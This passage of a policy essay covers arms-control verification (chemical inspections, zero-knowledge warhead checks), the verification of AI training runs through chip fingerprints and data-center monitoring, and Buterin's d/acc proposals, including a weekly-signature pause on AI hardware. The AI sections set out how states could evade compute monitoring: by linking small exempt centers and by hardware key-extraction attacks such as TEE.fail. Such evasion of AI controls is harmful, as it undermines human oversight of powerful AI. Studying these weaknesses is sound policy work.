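The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, though they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles before that. Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, under rules called managed access. The host may:

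- remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit chemical tests to whether particular banned chemicals or their traces are present
- let inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. For example, it might keep a missile's guidance system covered but let an inspector measure the covered object to confirm that it is too small to be a chemical reactor.

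Inspecting a random selection of buildings protects most of a site's secrets but can miss a violation. If two of 50 buildings contain illegal equipment and inspectors choose ten, they have about a 36 percent chance of entering at least one that does. The host doesn't know in advance which ten they will choose, so it can't focus on removing evidence from those.

No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and apparently none has since. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested a challenge inspection. More recently it accused Sudan of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions, and Sudan set up its own committee to investigate, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference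 of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. The Sudan and Ukraine disputes concern use, which the OPCW investigates separately. According to UNIDIR (2023), a United Nations research institute, the OPCW has responded to less serious problems with gentler measures, ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance.

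An accuser also has reason to fear that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find proof at an illegal site half the time, because the host has up to five days to clean up. The inspectors then have a 60 percent chance of finding nothing. If that happens, the accuser should still think there is about a 67 percent chance that the site is illegal, but the host can claim that the inspection cleared it. The accuser may also have revealed how it learned about the site, and the host may demand an inspection in return.

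### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Past nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easy to count. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead before its owner dismantled it. Otherwise, the owner could dismantle a fake and keep the weapon. But an image good enough to expose a fake would also reveal the warhead's design.

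One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures a warhead but shows only a green or red light. The host fears that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light. Modern chips contain millions of tiny parts, so neither side can easily rule out such tampering.

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak looked for a test that would never record the secret. They illustrate the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs, and Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the pair he has not seen. If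 each bag holds 40 marbles and each of those buckets already held 513, Bob counts 553 in both and learns that the bags match without learning how many marbles they held.

The same three researchers developed a version for warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors, which would normally produce an image like an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors have no electronics, and their bubbles last, so the host can add some before the measurement.

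1. The host and the inspector agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles per detector.
2. In private, the host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. If the number at one position is 300, he preloads that detector with 700. If it is 550 at another, he preloads 450.
3. The inspector chooses which set of detectors to use with the object under test and which to use with a reference warhead that she believes is genuine.
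4. The neutron beam adds the missing bubbles. If the objects match, every detector reads about 1,000, and the image is flat.

The preloads are the complement of the genuine warhead's image, so adding that image leaves only a number that both sides already knew.

A fake would give different totals. Suppose it lets through enough neutrons to produce 340 bubbles where the genuine warhead would produce 300. The detector then reads 1,040 instead of 1,000. But neutrons arrive at random, and the typical random variation in a count is about its square root, here 32. The fake's excess of 40 is only about 1.3 times that, and a genuine warhead would exceed 1,000 by at least 40 about one time in ten.

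A longer measurement distinguishes the fake warhead from the genuine one. With 25 times as many counts, the preload is 17,500, the genuine warhead adds 7,500, and the fake adds 8,500. The fake's excess grows 25-fold to 1,000, while the typical variation grows only fivefold to about 158. The excess is now more than six times the variation, and a genuine warhead would produce one that large by chance less than once in a billion tests.

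Inspectors can also combine many detectors. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser and colleagues simulated inspections of a test object whose tungsten rings had been replaced with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the inspections missed the substitution less than 1 percent of the time, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of valid objects for retesting.

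The random variation could reveal the secret if the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time. Only the 300 from the beam would then vary, typically by about 17, and an inspector who saw enough repeated tests could infer the 300 from the size of that variation. The host prevents this by preloading with neutrons too, so the preload also varies at random around 700. The total then varies by about 32 whatever the split between preload and beam.

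### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

A dishonest host could try to hide the fake by preloading its detector with 660 bubbles instead of 700, so that the fake's 340 would bring the total to 1,000. This works only if he knows which detector the inspector will use with the fake.

| Detector | Total with the reference warhead | Total with the fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Preloaded with 700** | 1,000 | 1,040 |
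| **Preloaded with 660** | 960 | 1,000 |

If the inspector assigns the detectors at random, she has a 50 percent chance of making the wrong match and getting totals of 960 and 1,040. In practice, she would need the longer measurement to distinguish these totals reliably from 1,000. Over five rounds, the host has about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection every time.

A single round can be harder to cheat when it includes more objects. Suppose a host presents nine fakes and one reference warhead, with nine rigged preloads and one honest one. He is certain to escape detection only if the inspector happens to pair the honest preload with the reference warhead, a one in ten chance. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that his total chance of escape is 19 percent if a mismatched pairing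 also passes 10 percent of the time.

Objects that match each other may all be fakes. A panel led by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noted this problem in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). A host could present a hundred identical empty containers and pass every comparison. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that she trusts, perhaps one taken from a missile she picks at random from those on duty. She then has to keep track of it for as long as it serves as the treaty's reference.

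The panel also warned that mistakes leak secrets. If the beam failed to turn on, the inspector would count 700 bubbles and could subtract that from 1,000 to get 300. A slight misalignment would reveal the warhead's edges. Even a successful demonstration that the equipment rejects fakes would reveal part of the preload.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector sees how the totals vary but not where they differ. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes another. The inspector photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped while the host privately checks that nothing has gone wrong. If the host releases the detectors, the inspector can count the bubbles and use the photographs to confirm that the host has not changed them. But the host could claim an accident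 whenever a fake warhead failed the test, so the inspector would have to limit how many results the host could withhold.

### What experiments have shown

At Princeton, Philippe and colleagues carried out the first physical demonstration, using two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors, each recording a total of about 1,200 bubbles. A matching arrangement gave readings consistent with random variation. Three of the four fakes they tried, made by reversing the arrangement, adding a steel cube or removing one, gave unmistakable differences. The fourth, made by replacing a steel cube with an aluminum one, was harder to detect, because a matching object would look at least that different about 1.3 percent of the time. They recommended a stricter test or more measurements for such cases.

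Each isotope in nuclear material absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an MIT experiment that combined this property with a filter of secret composition. Inspectors measure the object and the filter together, so they can work out the combined amount of each isotope but not how much belongs to the object. The experiment used a large neutron facility.

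*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller version that replaced the usual computer with a circuit of about 500 ordinary electrical parts, large enough for inspectors to X-ray or cut open. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only during certain millionths of a second. It counted neutrons at one energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly and at another where it does not. The ratio of the two counts was about 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference of six times the combined uncertainty.

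The experiment compared flat pieces of metal, not realistic warhead components. It included neither plutonium nor fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source varied by more than 15 percent within one day, so the main result uses only the two days when it was stable.

Kowitt and colleagues suggest having the inspectors supply several identical copies of the equipment, to keep them from hiding a recorder in it. The host picks all but two to take apart. If the inspectors had tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that both survived would be one in 45. If they had tampered with only one, its chance of surviving would rise to one in five.

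Sandia has since built two devices that need no secret preload. In the final report on the COGNIZANT project, Marleau (2025) explains that two objects stand on opposite sides of a detector while a patterned shield rotates around it. Wherever the shield is open toward one object, it is closed toward the other. If each object contributes 100 counts through an opening and 20 through the shield, the total is always 120. If the second object contributes 130 and 26, the total alternates between 126 and 150 as a simple half-shield turns, so the inspector knows that the objects differ.

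In August 2025 the team tested both devices at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. They used two warhead-like assemblies without explosives or electrical parts and reported that the devices could confirm a match and detect a difference. But they may have confirmed the match by measuring the same assembly twice, in which case the test left out the small manufacturing differences between real warheads. Those differences could make a genuine warhead fail the check or reveal something about its design.

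These experiments make the physics look promising, but no country has yet verified the dismantling of another country's warheads under a treaty. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

### Checking large AI training runs

Countries that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems would face a similar problem. An AI developer's secrets include its training data, code, model architecture and model weights (the numbers the model learns). Inspectors would need to find out whether a training run broke the agreed rules, but they shouldn't learn enough to copy the model.

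Modern proposals largely start from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his plan, specialized AI chips would occasionally save a short code, or fingerprint, computed from the weights they were working on. The owner would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each came from a permitted run. A computer that both sides trusted could check the record by repeating parts of the training, so inspectors would not have to see the weights.

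The order matters for the same reason as in the warhead test: the chips save their fingerprints before the owner knows which ones inspectors will choose. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of the 1,000 holds a fingerprint from that run, inspectors who sample 300 chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling declared chips would find none of the 1,000 if they were in a building the country never declared, so Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory to their owners.

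*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confirming the number and type of chips in each data center by inspection and continuous monitoring, and exempting centers that could not support a large training run. The main weakness is that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. If centers with fewer than 1,000 chips were exempt, a government could link fifty centers of 900 chips each, for a total of 45,000. The study also looks for ways to verify how chips are being used without switching them off, because they may be running valuable services.

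*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six partly independent layers of verification, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. They include security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. Many of the technical parts remain unbuilt or untested against a determined government.

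| Method | What it could show | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical counts of chips** | How much computing power a site has | Inspectors could start with familiar methods, but no AI treaty gives them access |
| **Saved fingerprints of weights** | Which training run used a chip | Mainly a design |
| **Signed reports from secure chips** | Which program a chip is running | On sale, but mainly for customers who trust the chip's security |
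| **Zero-knowledge proofs of AI calculations** | That a model produced a result correctly | Working research software, but expensive for large models |
| **Separate monitoring devices** | Whether a data center's activity fits its declaration | Mostly designs and early prototypes |

Some existing products come close to what inspectors would need. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, sells some that can sign a report about the software they are running. In December 2025 it said it had built optional software that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in. Neither gives inspectors strong evidence when a hostile government owns the machines. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected server processors through equipment attached to their memory. A government could take its time carrying out the same kind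 of attack in its own data centers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that earlier zero-knowledge proof systems also failed to hide the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

### Looking for undeclared activity

Inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is true, and a complete one, in which nothing is missing. Zero-knowledge methods mainly test correctness. If a country declares 1,000 warheads and hides another 50, all 1,000 can pass inspection without revealing the others. Glaser and Goldston called the problem of covert warheads very important but left it outside their proposal.

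Syria shows how serious an incomplete declaration can be. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons program. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, the OPCW appeared by 2016 to have overseen the program's elimination, but investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The government that replaced Assad promised to cooperate. The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors visited a military base in January 2026 to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Syria's cleanup included destroying 42 munitions that August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

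Outsiders have four main ways to look for what a government has left out.

| Method | What it finds best | Whose help it needs | How a government can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environmental sampling** | Traces of uranium, plutonium or nerve agents | Usually the host's, to get near the site | Clean the site or refuse access |
| **Supply-chain accounting** | Chips and specialized machines from a few makers | The suppliers' | Smuggle them or make them at home |
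| **Satellite images** | Construction, excavation and large power supplies | Nobody's on the ground | Use an ordinary building or dig in secret |
| **Whistleblowers** | Almost any program that employs people | A worker's | Keep the staff small, seal the border or threaten relatives |

Environmental sampling can contradict a declaration even when inspectors see very little. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at its laboratory and analyzed the particles they collected. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last purified. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In 2008 inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar, although Syria had cleared away the ruins of its reactor. In both cases inspectors could take samples only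 because the government had let them in.

Supply-chain accounting doesn't need the suspect's permission, but small errors can hide a large program. Suppose factories have made 5 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for all but 2 percent. The missing 100,000 may be broken, miscounted or running together in a secret data center. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the center needs 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites might find its power lines or waste heat. Chip accounting and satellite imagery work well together for large AI projects, but less well for projects that need only a few thousand chips.

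Whistleblowers can explain the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above. They need a safe way to contact outsiders, and often a safe way to leave the country. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqis and their families out of Iraq for interviews. Guaranteeing people the right to leave their country would therefore help verification as well as personal freedom.

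Using several methods makes detection much more likely if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four has a 10 percent chance per year of exposing a secret program. One method alone would miss a five-year program 59 percent of the time, but all four together would miss it only 12 percent. These figures assume that the methods fail independently, and a strong shield makes that less likely. A government that refuses inspectors, closes its borders and builds underground weakens sampling, whistleblowing and satellite images all at once.

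Small biological laboratories are the hardest to verify, even without a shield. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system. A laboratory may need no large building or unusual power supply, and traces of a natural germ may have an innocent explanation. Sampling would help if inspectors already suspected the right room, but they would probably need somebody who worked there to tell them which one.

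## How defensive accelerationism answers the two objections

Vitalik Buterin's program, d/acc, provides an answer to the fear of hidden weapons that does not rely on inspectors or informers, because nobody has to find a secret laboratory in advance if the weapon it makes does little harm. It also provides several answers to the fear of impregnable tyrannies. Buterin gives some of these himself, and others follow from his premises.

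| Reply | Objection it answers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Back only defenses that spread power** | Impregnable tyranny | Buterin |
| **Without strong defenses, one tyrant may rule everyone** | Impregnable tyranny | Buterin supplies the premise, but the comparison with local tyrannies is an extension |
| **Give subjects private communication, local energy and local production** | Impregnable tyranny | Buterin promotes the tools, but their use against a shielded ruler is an extension |
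| **Blunt attacks that nobody foresaw** | Hidden weapons | Buterin argues this for pandemics, and it extends to secret programs |
| **Accept a few limited controls** | Hidden weapons | Buterin, for AI |

### Backing only defenses that spread power

Buterin wants technology that makes defense easier without giving central authorities more power. In *d/acc* he adds that it should keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". These conditions rule out castles and automated police forces.

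He also thinks central control is often dangerous in itself, and gives Covid as an example. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, though nobody has established that it did, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Dictators can copy open designs. How much this helps them depends on whether their subjects exploit the weakness that the design fixes. Subjects do not use epidemics against their rulers, so they lose little if a ministry installs air filters. They do sometimes break into a ministry's computers and publish what they find. Secure software would stop this, but it would also stop the ministry from breaking into their phones. Since governments can usually spend far more on hacking than their subjects can, better security for everyone probably helps subjects on balance, provided they are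 free to use it.

A ruler could take a secure phone design, add a monitoring program and ban every other model. Buterin wants people to be able to detect such changes. In an essay that ChainCatcher translated, he calls for software, hardware and even biotechnology to be open and verifiable, ideally by their users. A user who has read an open design still needs a way to check that her own phone follows it. Buterin argues that even the possibility of a backdoor makes people trust only products made by insiders.

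Nielsen points out that only a tiny fraction of people can modify open-source software in practice. Few could inspect a chip either, but one expert who finds a backdoor can warn everyone else. If one person in 10,000 had the skill, a country of 50 million would have 5,000 experts. That would probably be enough in a free country, but a dictator could watch or employ all of them. Verifiable devices may therefore do more to stop a free government from secretly building a surveillance system than to free people who already live under one.

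Nielsen also doubts that anyone can neatly sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. A vaccine saves lives, but a group that controls the supply can kill people by withholding it. Buterin prefers vaccines that many medical facilities could make from published instructions. That is a good answer in this case, but it does not help with defenses that only a large organization can build.

### One global tyranny or several local ones

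Buterin thinks a world where attack is easy is always at risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in power permanently. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he takes seriously the fear of a totalitarian world government that nobody could escape. This suggests another reply to the first objection: although strong defenses may preserve some local tyrannies, weak ones may lead to a single tyranny over everyone.

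He also explains how a small lead in AI could grow into control of the world. If two rivals both double their power every year, a 10 percent lead stays at 10 percent. But if each rival's yearly growth rate, in percent, equals its current power, rivals that start at 110 and 100 reach about 6,611 and 4,200 after three years, a 57 percent lead. A sudden discovery could widen the gap even faster.

To compare the two kinds of world, suppose that where attack is easy, there is a 30 percent chance that one power takes over the world and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that its rule is a permanent tyranny. Ignoring shorter tyrannies, the expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 15 percent.

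Suppose the chance of a single world ruler in the well-defended world is only 2 percent, which adds 1 percentage point to the expected share. Otherwise there are many societies of equal size. A free society lasts 1,000 years on average before it becomes a tyranny, and a tyranny lasts *D* years on average before it becomes free again. In the long run, *D*/(1,000 + *D*) of the societies are tyrannies.

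| Average length of a local tyranny | Share of societies that are tyrannies | Expected share of humanity under tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| **50 years** | 5% | 6% |
| **83 years** | 8% | 9% |
| **167 years** | 14% | 15% |
| **500 years** | 33% | 34% |
| **Never ends** | 100% | 99% |

The comparison depends mainly on how long local tyrannies last. With these figures, the well-defended world is better if they last less than about 167 years on average. In the earlier example, a regime safe from foreigners, coups and uprisings had a 1.2 percent yearly risk of ending, so it would last about 83 years on average. The reply therefore succeeds if a shielded regime can still end when its leaders die or change their minds, but not if loyal machines can remove those risks too.

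The result also depends on the chance of world conquest. If it were 10 percent instead of 30, local tyrannies would have to end within about 43 years on average for the well-defended world to be better. The lower figure may be more realistic, because weapons that can only destroy may produce ruins or a standoff instead of a world ruler. But the calculation leaves out the people such weapons would kill, which makes the world where attack is easy look better than it is.

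Someone might also care less about the average than about keeping at least one society free. Strong defenses do much better by that standard. They lower the chance of a permanent tyranny over everyone from 15 percent to 1 percent, and many local tyrannies would still leave free countries that could take in refugees. This advantage disappears if local tyrannies never end, since every free society would eventually become a tyranny.

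Strong defenses might not keep the chance of a world ruler as low as 2 percent. In a passage of *My techno-optimism* that Nielsen quotes, Buterin himself worries that a balance among many competing AIs is inherently unstable. Barnett and Scher doubt that having many AI developers would spread power evenly, because somebody could still seize it through extortion or similar methods. They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium if private companies continue with little regulation and high if the US government races to control AI. If the well-defended world had a 20 percent chance of a single ruler, its expected share under tyranny would be about 16 percent, even if local tyrannies lasted only 83 years.

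A recent essay in The Course Correct objects to describing a whole world as favoring attack or defense. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to invade country B as B spends to resist, but B can invade A for a sixth of what A would spend to resist. The two balances are 3:1 and 1:6, and their product, 1:2, favors attack. B has a strong reason to invade, and A, knowing this, may strike first. If A fortified its border until B's invasion cost as much as A's resistance, the product would be 3:1 and both countries would do better not to invade.

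The essay calls the belief that innovation alone will make the world safe "naive defensive acceleration", and argues that alliances and competent political institutions matter more. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects better defenses alone to bring peace, but it doesn't show that defenses are useless, since fortification makes both countries safer in this example.

### Private communication, local energy and local production

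Buterin's more recent writing emphasizes privacy. ForkLog reports that in April 2025 he recommended cryptographic tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, more computing on people's own devices, and cameras and brain implants whose workings people can verify. *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (Coinspeaker, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 post he also called for people to run AI models locally. According to erdscribe, he wants people who use remote models to be able to pay without linking their requests to their identity.

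These tools would give subjects some protection from a ruler who controls the country's large companies. A dissident who asks a company's AI model how to organize a strike reveals her plan to the company. She could keep the plan private by running a model on her own laptop. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and helps people coordinate without taking away their freedom.

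The police can still force someone to unlock a laptop, but they can't do this to everyone. In a country of 50 million people with one device each, if 10,000 officers each forced one person a week, they would open about 520,000 devices in a year, or roughly 1 percent of the total.

This protection weakens if the police know whom to arrest. If the country has 50,000 active dissidents and AI can pick them out by their movements and purchases, 10,000 officers could question all of them in five weeks. Nielsen quotes Buterin's fear that AI could let a "5-person board" keep tight control of a whole country. Private messages would help only if movements and purchases were hidden too, and a ruler could ban the tools that hid them.

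Buterin also likes solar panels and batteries because they make households and towns less dependent on central suppliers. A government can shut down a rebellious city's electricity grid in minutes, but it can't do the same to thousands of rooftop solar panels. Clinics that can make their own vaccines would also be harder to cut off.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that small groups can buy and use solar panels but can't make them. Panel factories need materials and machines from many other places, so local energy still depends on large suppliers. This matters less in a short crisis than in a long one. A household that already has panels may have electricity for decades, but a ruler can stop new panels at the border or send police to remove installed ones. The dependence is worse for computer chips, which come from a few very expensive factories.

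Self-sufficiency can also help the ruler. A country that makes its own energy and medicine is less vulnerable to sanctions, and a palace with its own power supply can keep running during a strike by electricity workers. Rulers often hold back because they need their subjects' labor or their neighbors' trade. Local production therefore restrains a ruler most when it reduces his subjects' dependence on him more than it reduces his dependence on them.

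### Blunting a weapon that nobody found

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing at first, because air filters and ventilation are already slowing the virus. About 60 percent then follow simple rules, putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying home after a positive test. The outbreak ends within two months.

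An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If the 60 percent who follow the rules neither caught nor spread the virus, infections per case would fall by 60 percent. For the epidemic to shrink, filters and ventilation would have to bring infections per case below 2.5 before the rules reduced them further. If the rules blocked only 70 percent of the infections that would pass through those people, the threshold would be about 1.7.

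| Infections per case without any defense | Cut needed from filters if the rules work perfectly | Cut needed if the rules block 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 17% | 43% |
| **6** | 58% | 71% |
| **12** | 79% | 86% |

The story is therefore plausible for a virus that spreads about as easily as the first strain of Covid. An engineered virus that spread four times as easily would require excellent filters nearly everywhere people meet.

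Filters have a great advantage over vaccines and tests against a secret biological weapon, because they work even when nobody defending against it knows what the germ is. Secure software can also protect against unknown attacks. If engineers have mathematically proved that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, an attacker cannot exploit such a flaw, even with a method nobody else has thought of.

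Such defenses greatly reduce how much outsiders have to discover in advance. In the earlier model of detection, outsiders stopped about 20 percent of well-hidden weapons programs. If broad defenses then blunted three in four of the attacks from the rest, about 20 percent of all the programs would end in catastrophe. To do as well by detection alone, outsiders would have to raise their yearly chance of finding a program from 5 percent to about 36 percent, which might require much more intrusive surveillance.

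Barnett and Scher reply that the defenses must work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five kinds of weapon and a 90 percent chance of an adequate defense against each, the chance of having all five defenses would be about 59 percent. An attacker who knew which weapon had no adequate defense would choose that one. Deterrence also can't be relied on against terrorists who are willing to die.

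Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is less pessimistic about biological weapons than Barnett and Scher. The Course Correct quotes him as writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology has "an asymmetry between attack and defense" but that future technology could conceivably shift it toward defense. Filters don't protect against germs that spread through food or insects, germs that kill crops, or nuclear explosions. A virus that spread silently for months might also infect much of the world before anyone updated an air tester.

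A defense can make an attack more tempting. In The Course Correct's example, a country doesn't use a contagious weapon because the disease might return and kill its own people. Its neighbor then builds impenetrable walls against an invasion, and the walls also keep the disease from coming back. If defenses kept three in four attacks from becoming catastrophes but made attacks four times as common, the number of catastrophes would not change.

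This danger is more serious for walls than for air filters. If both sides had filters, they would protect the target's people from the disease as well as the attacker's. The danger is greatest when the attacker has a protection that the target lacks, such as a secret vaccine. Sharing defenses widely makes that less likely, so Buterin's preference for open designs helps, even though dictators can copy them too. The Course Correct itself calls some defensive work in biotechnology very promising.

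Defenses also have to be in place before an attack. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, meaning that it benefits many people who do not pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. When a restaurant owner pays for an air filter, her customers' families benefit too. Nielsen says that even the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

Buterin proposes better ways to fund such work. In one, which he calls deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more to a particular result. Competing AI models then answer the many questions the jurors did not consider, and the system combines the models that best match the jurors' judgments. Deep funding might direct donations to neglected defenses, but it still depends on people donating enough money.

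### Liability and the weekly signatures

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that the defenses might come too late. If AI as capable as people is only three years away and superintelligent AI three years after that, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones. In *d/acc* he accepts two kinds of control for this purpose.

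Buterin's milder proposal is legal liability. People who use an AI system would pay for the harm it does, and the companies that develop it or offer it as a service would share some of the liability. Buterin also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable, so a laboratory would have to pay for the harm if an AI took over its machines. This would give owners a reason to improve their security without direction from a central agency. But no court could collect damages if civilization ended, and Buterin admits that liability does not reach armies and others who are above the law.

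If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a way to pause AI in an emergency.

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into ordinary people's computers.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies cannot keep one country's machines running while they stop another's.

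The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years, so that people could use the pause to build defenses. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the machines. Suppose each body has an independent 80 percent chance of withholding its signature in a real emergency and a 5 percent chance per year of withholding it for a bad reason. The machines would stop in about 99 percent of emergencies, but they would also have a 14 percent chance per year of stopping needlessly. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall below 1 percent, but the machines would keep running in about one emergency in ten.

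The plan also requires nearly every large data center to take part. If machines without the chip made up a fifth of the world's computing power, the plan could cut that power by at most 80 percent. Buterin suggests random inspections, but a well-defended government that made its own chips could refuse them. He rejects a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for the United States to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits. Buterin wants the same limits for everyone, which requires the rivals to agree to them.

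This concedes that some central power may be necessary. Blockworks (2025) quotes the principle of "no indispensable intermediaries" from the Trustless Manifesto, a statement of Ethereum's values that Buterin helped write. Under the weekly-signature plan, each of the three bodies is indispensable to every large AI data center in the world.

The concession is limited, because the bodies could stop the machines but could not read what was on them, tell them what to do or exempt a favored army's machines. This is much less power than a world government or the operators of Bostrom's surveillance system would have. It could still be dangerous if hospitals, banks and factories came to depend on AI, because any one of the three bodies could then demand a great deal in return for its signature. The threat to withhold it would be less credible because doing so would also hurt that body's own supporters.

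Barnett and Scher want a more ambitious "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, perhaps for decades. They rate the risks of misuse and war under this plan as low and the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium. Buterin's version would concentrate less power, but he calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps". He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If nobody has finished the defenses by then, a longer pause would mean controlling ordinary people's computers, which his plan deliberately avoids.

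Better algorithms also shorten the pause. If each year's improvements let the same computing power do three times as much, they would offset a 90 percent cut in computing power in about two years and a 99 percent cut in about four. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need computers to test them.

In November 2026 Buterin used the same trend to argue that slowing AI would do little harm. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he defended opponents of new data centers, days after voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on the subject. Buterin argued that today's data centers will be able to do within four years what bigger ones could do in two, and that the world needs the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. He thought slowing AI by a year would delay the rest of science by much less than a year.

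Buterin still opposes letting a trusted group win the race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes his criticism of "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. He prefers wider access to defensive tools and to open-weight models, which anyone can download. He also favors splitting the weights of some models, which could keep any holder from running them alone.

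Vitalik Buterin's followers seem to share his distrust of monopoly. In each of nine Twitter polls he ran in 2023, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to giving one group a monopoly on it. Nielsen objects that people who follow a co-founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to dislike central control.

Open models fit the aim of spreading power, but they make a pause less effective. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, they can run it on machines that need no signatures. Barnett and Scher fear that open releases would also help terrorists make biological weapons. Buterin's two commitments are compatible only if developers limit open releases to models that the world's defenses can already handle, and someone would have to judge which models qualify.

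The weekly signatures would also do little about weapons work that doesn't need large data centers. A biological laboratory that already had the necessary knowledge and materials could keep working throughout the pause.
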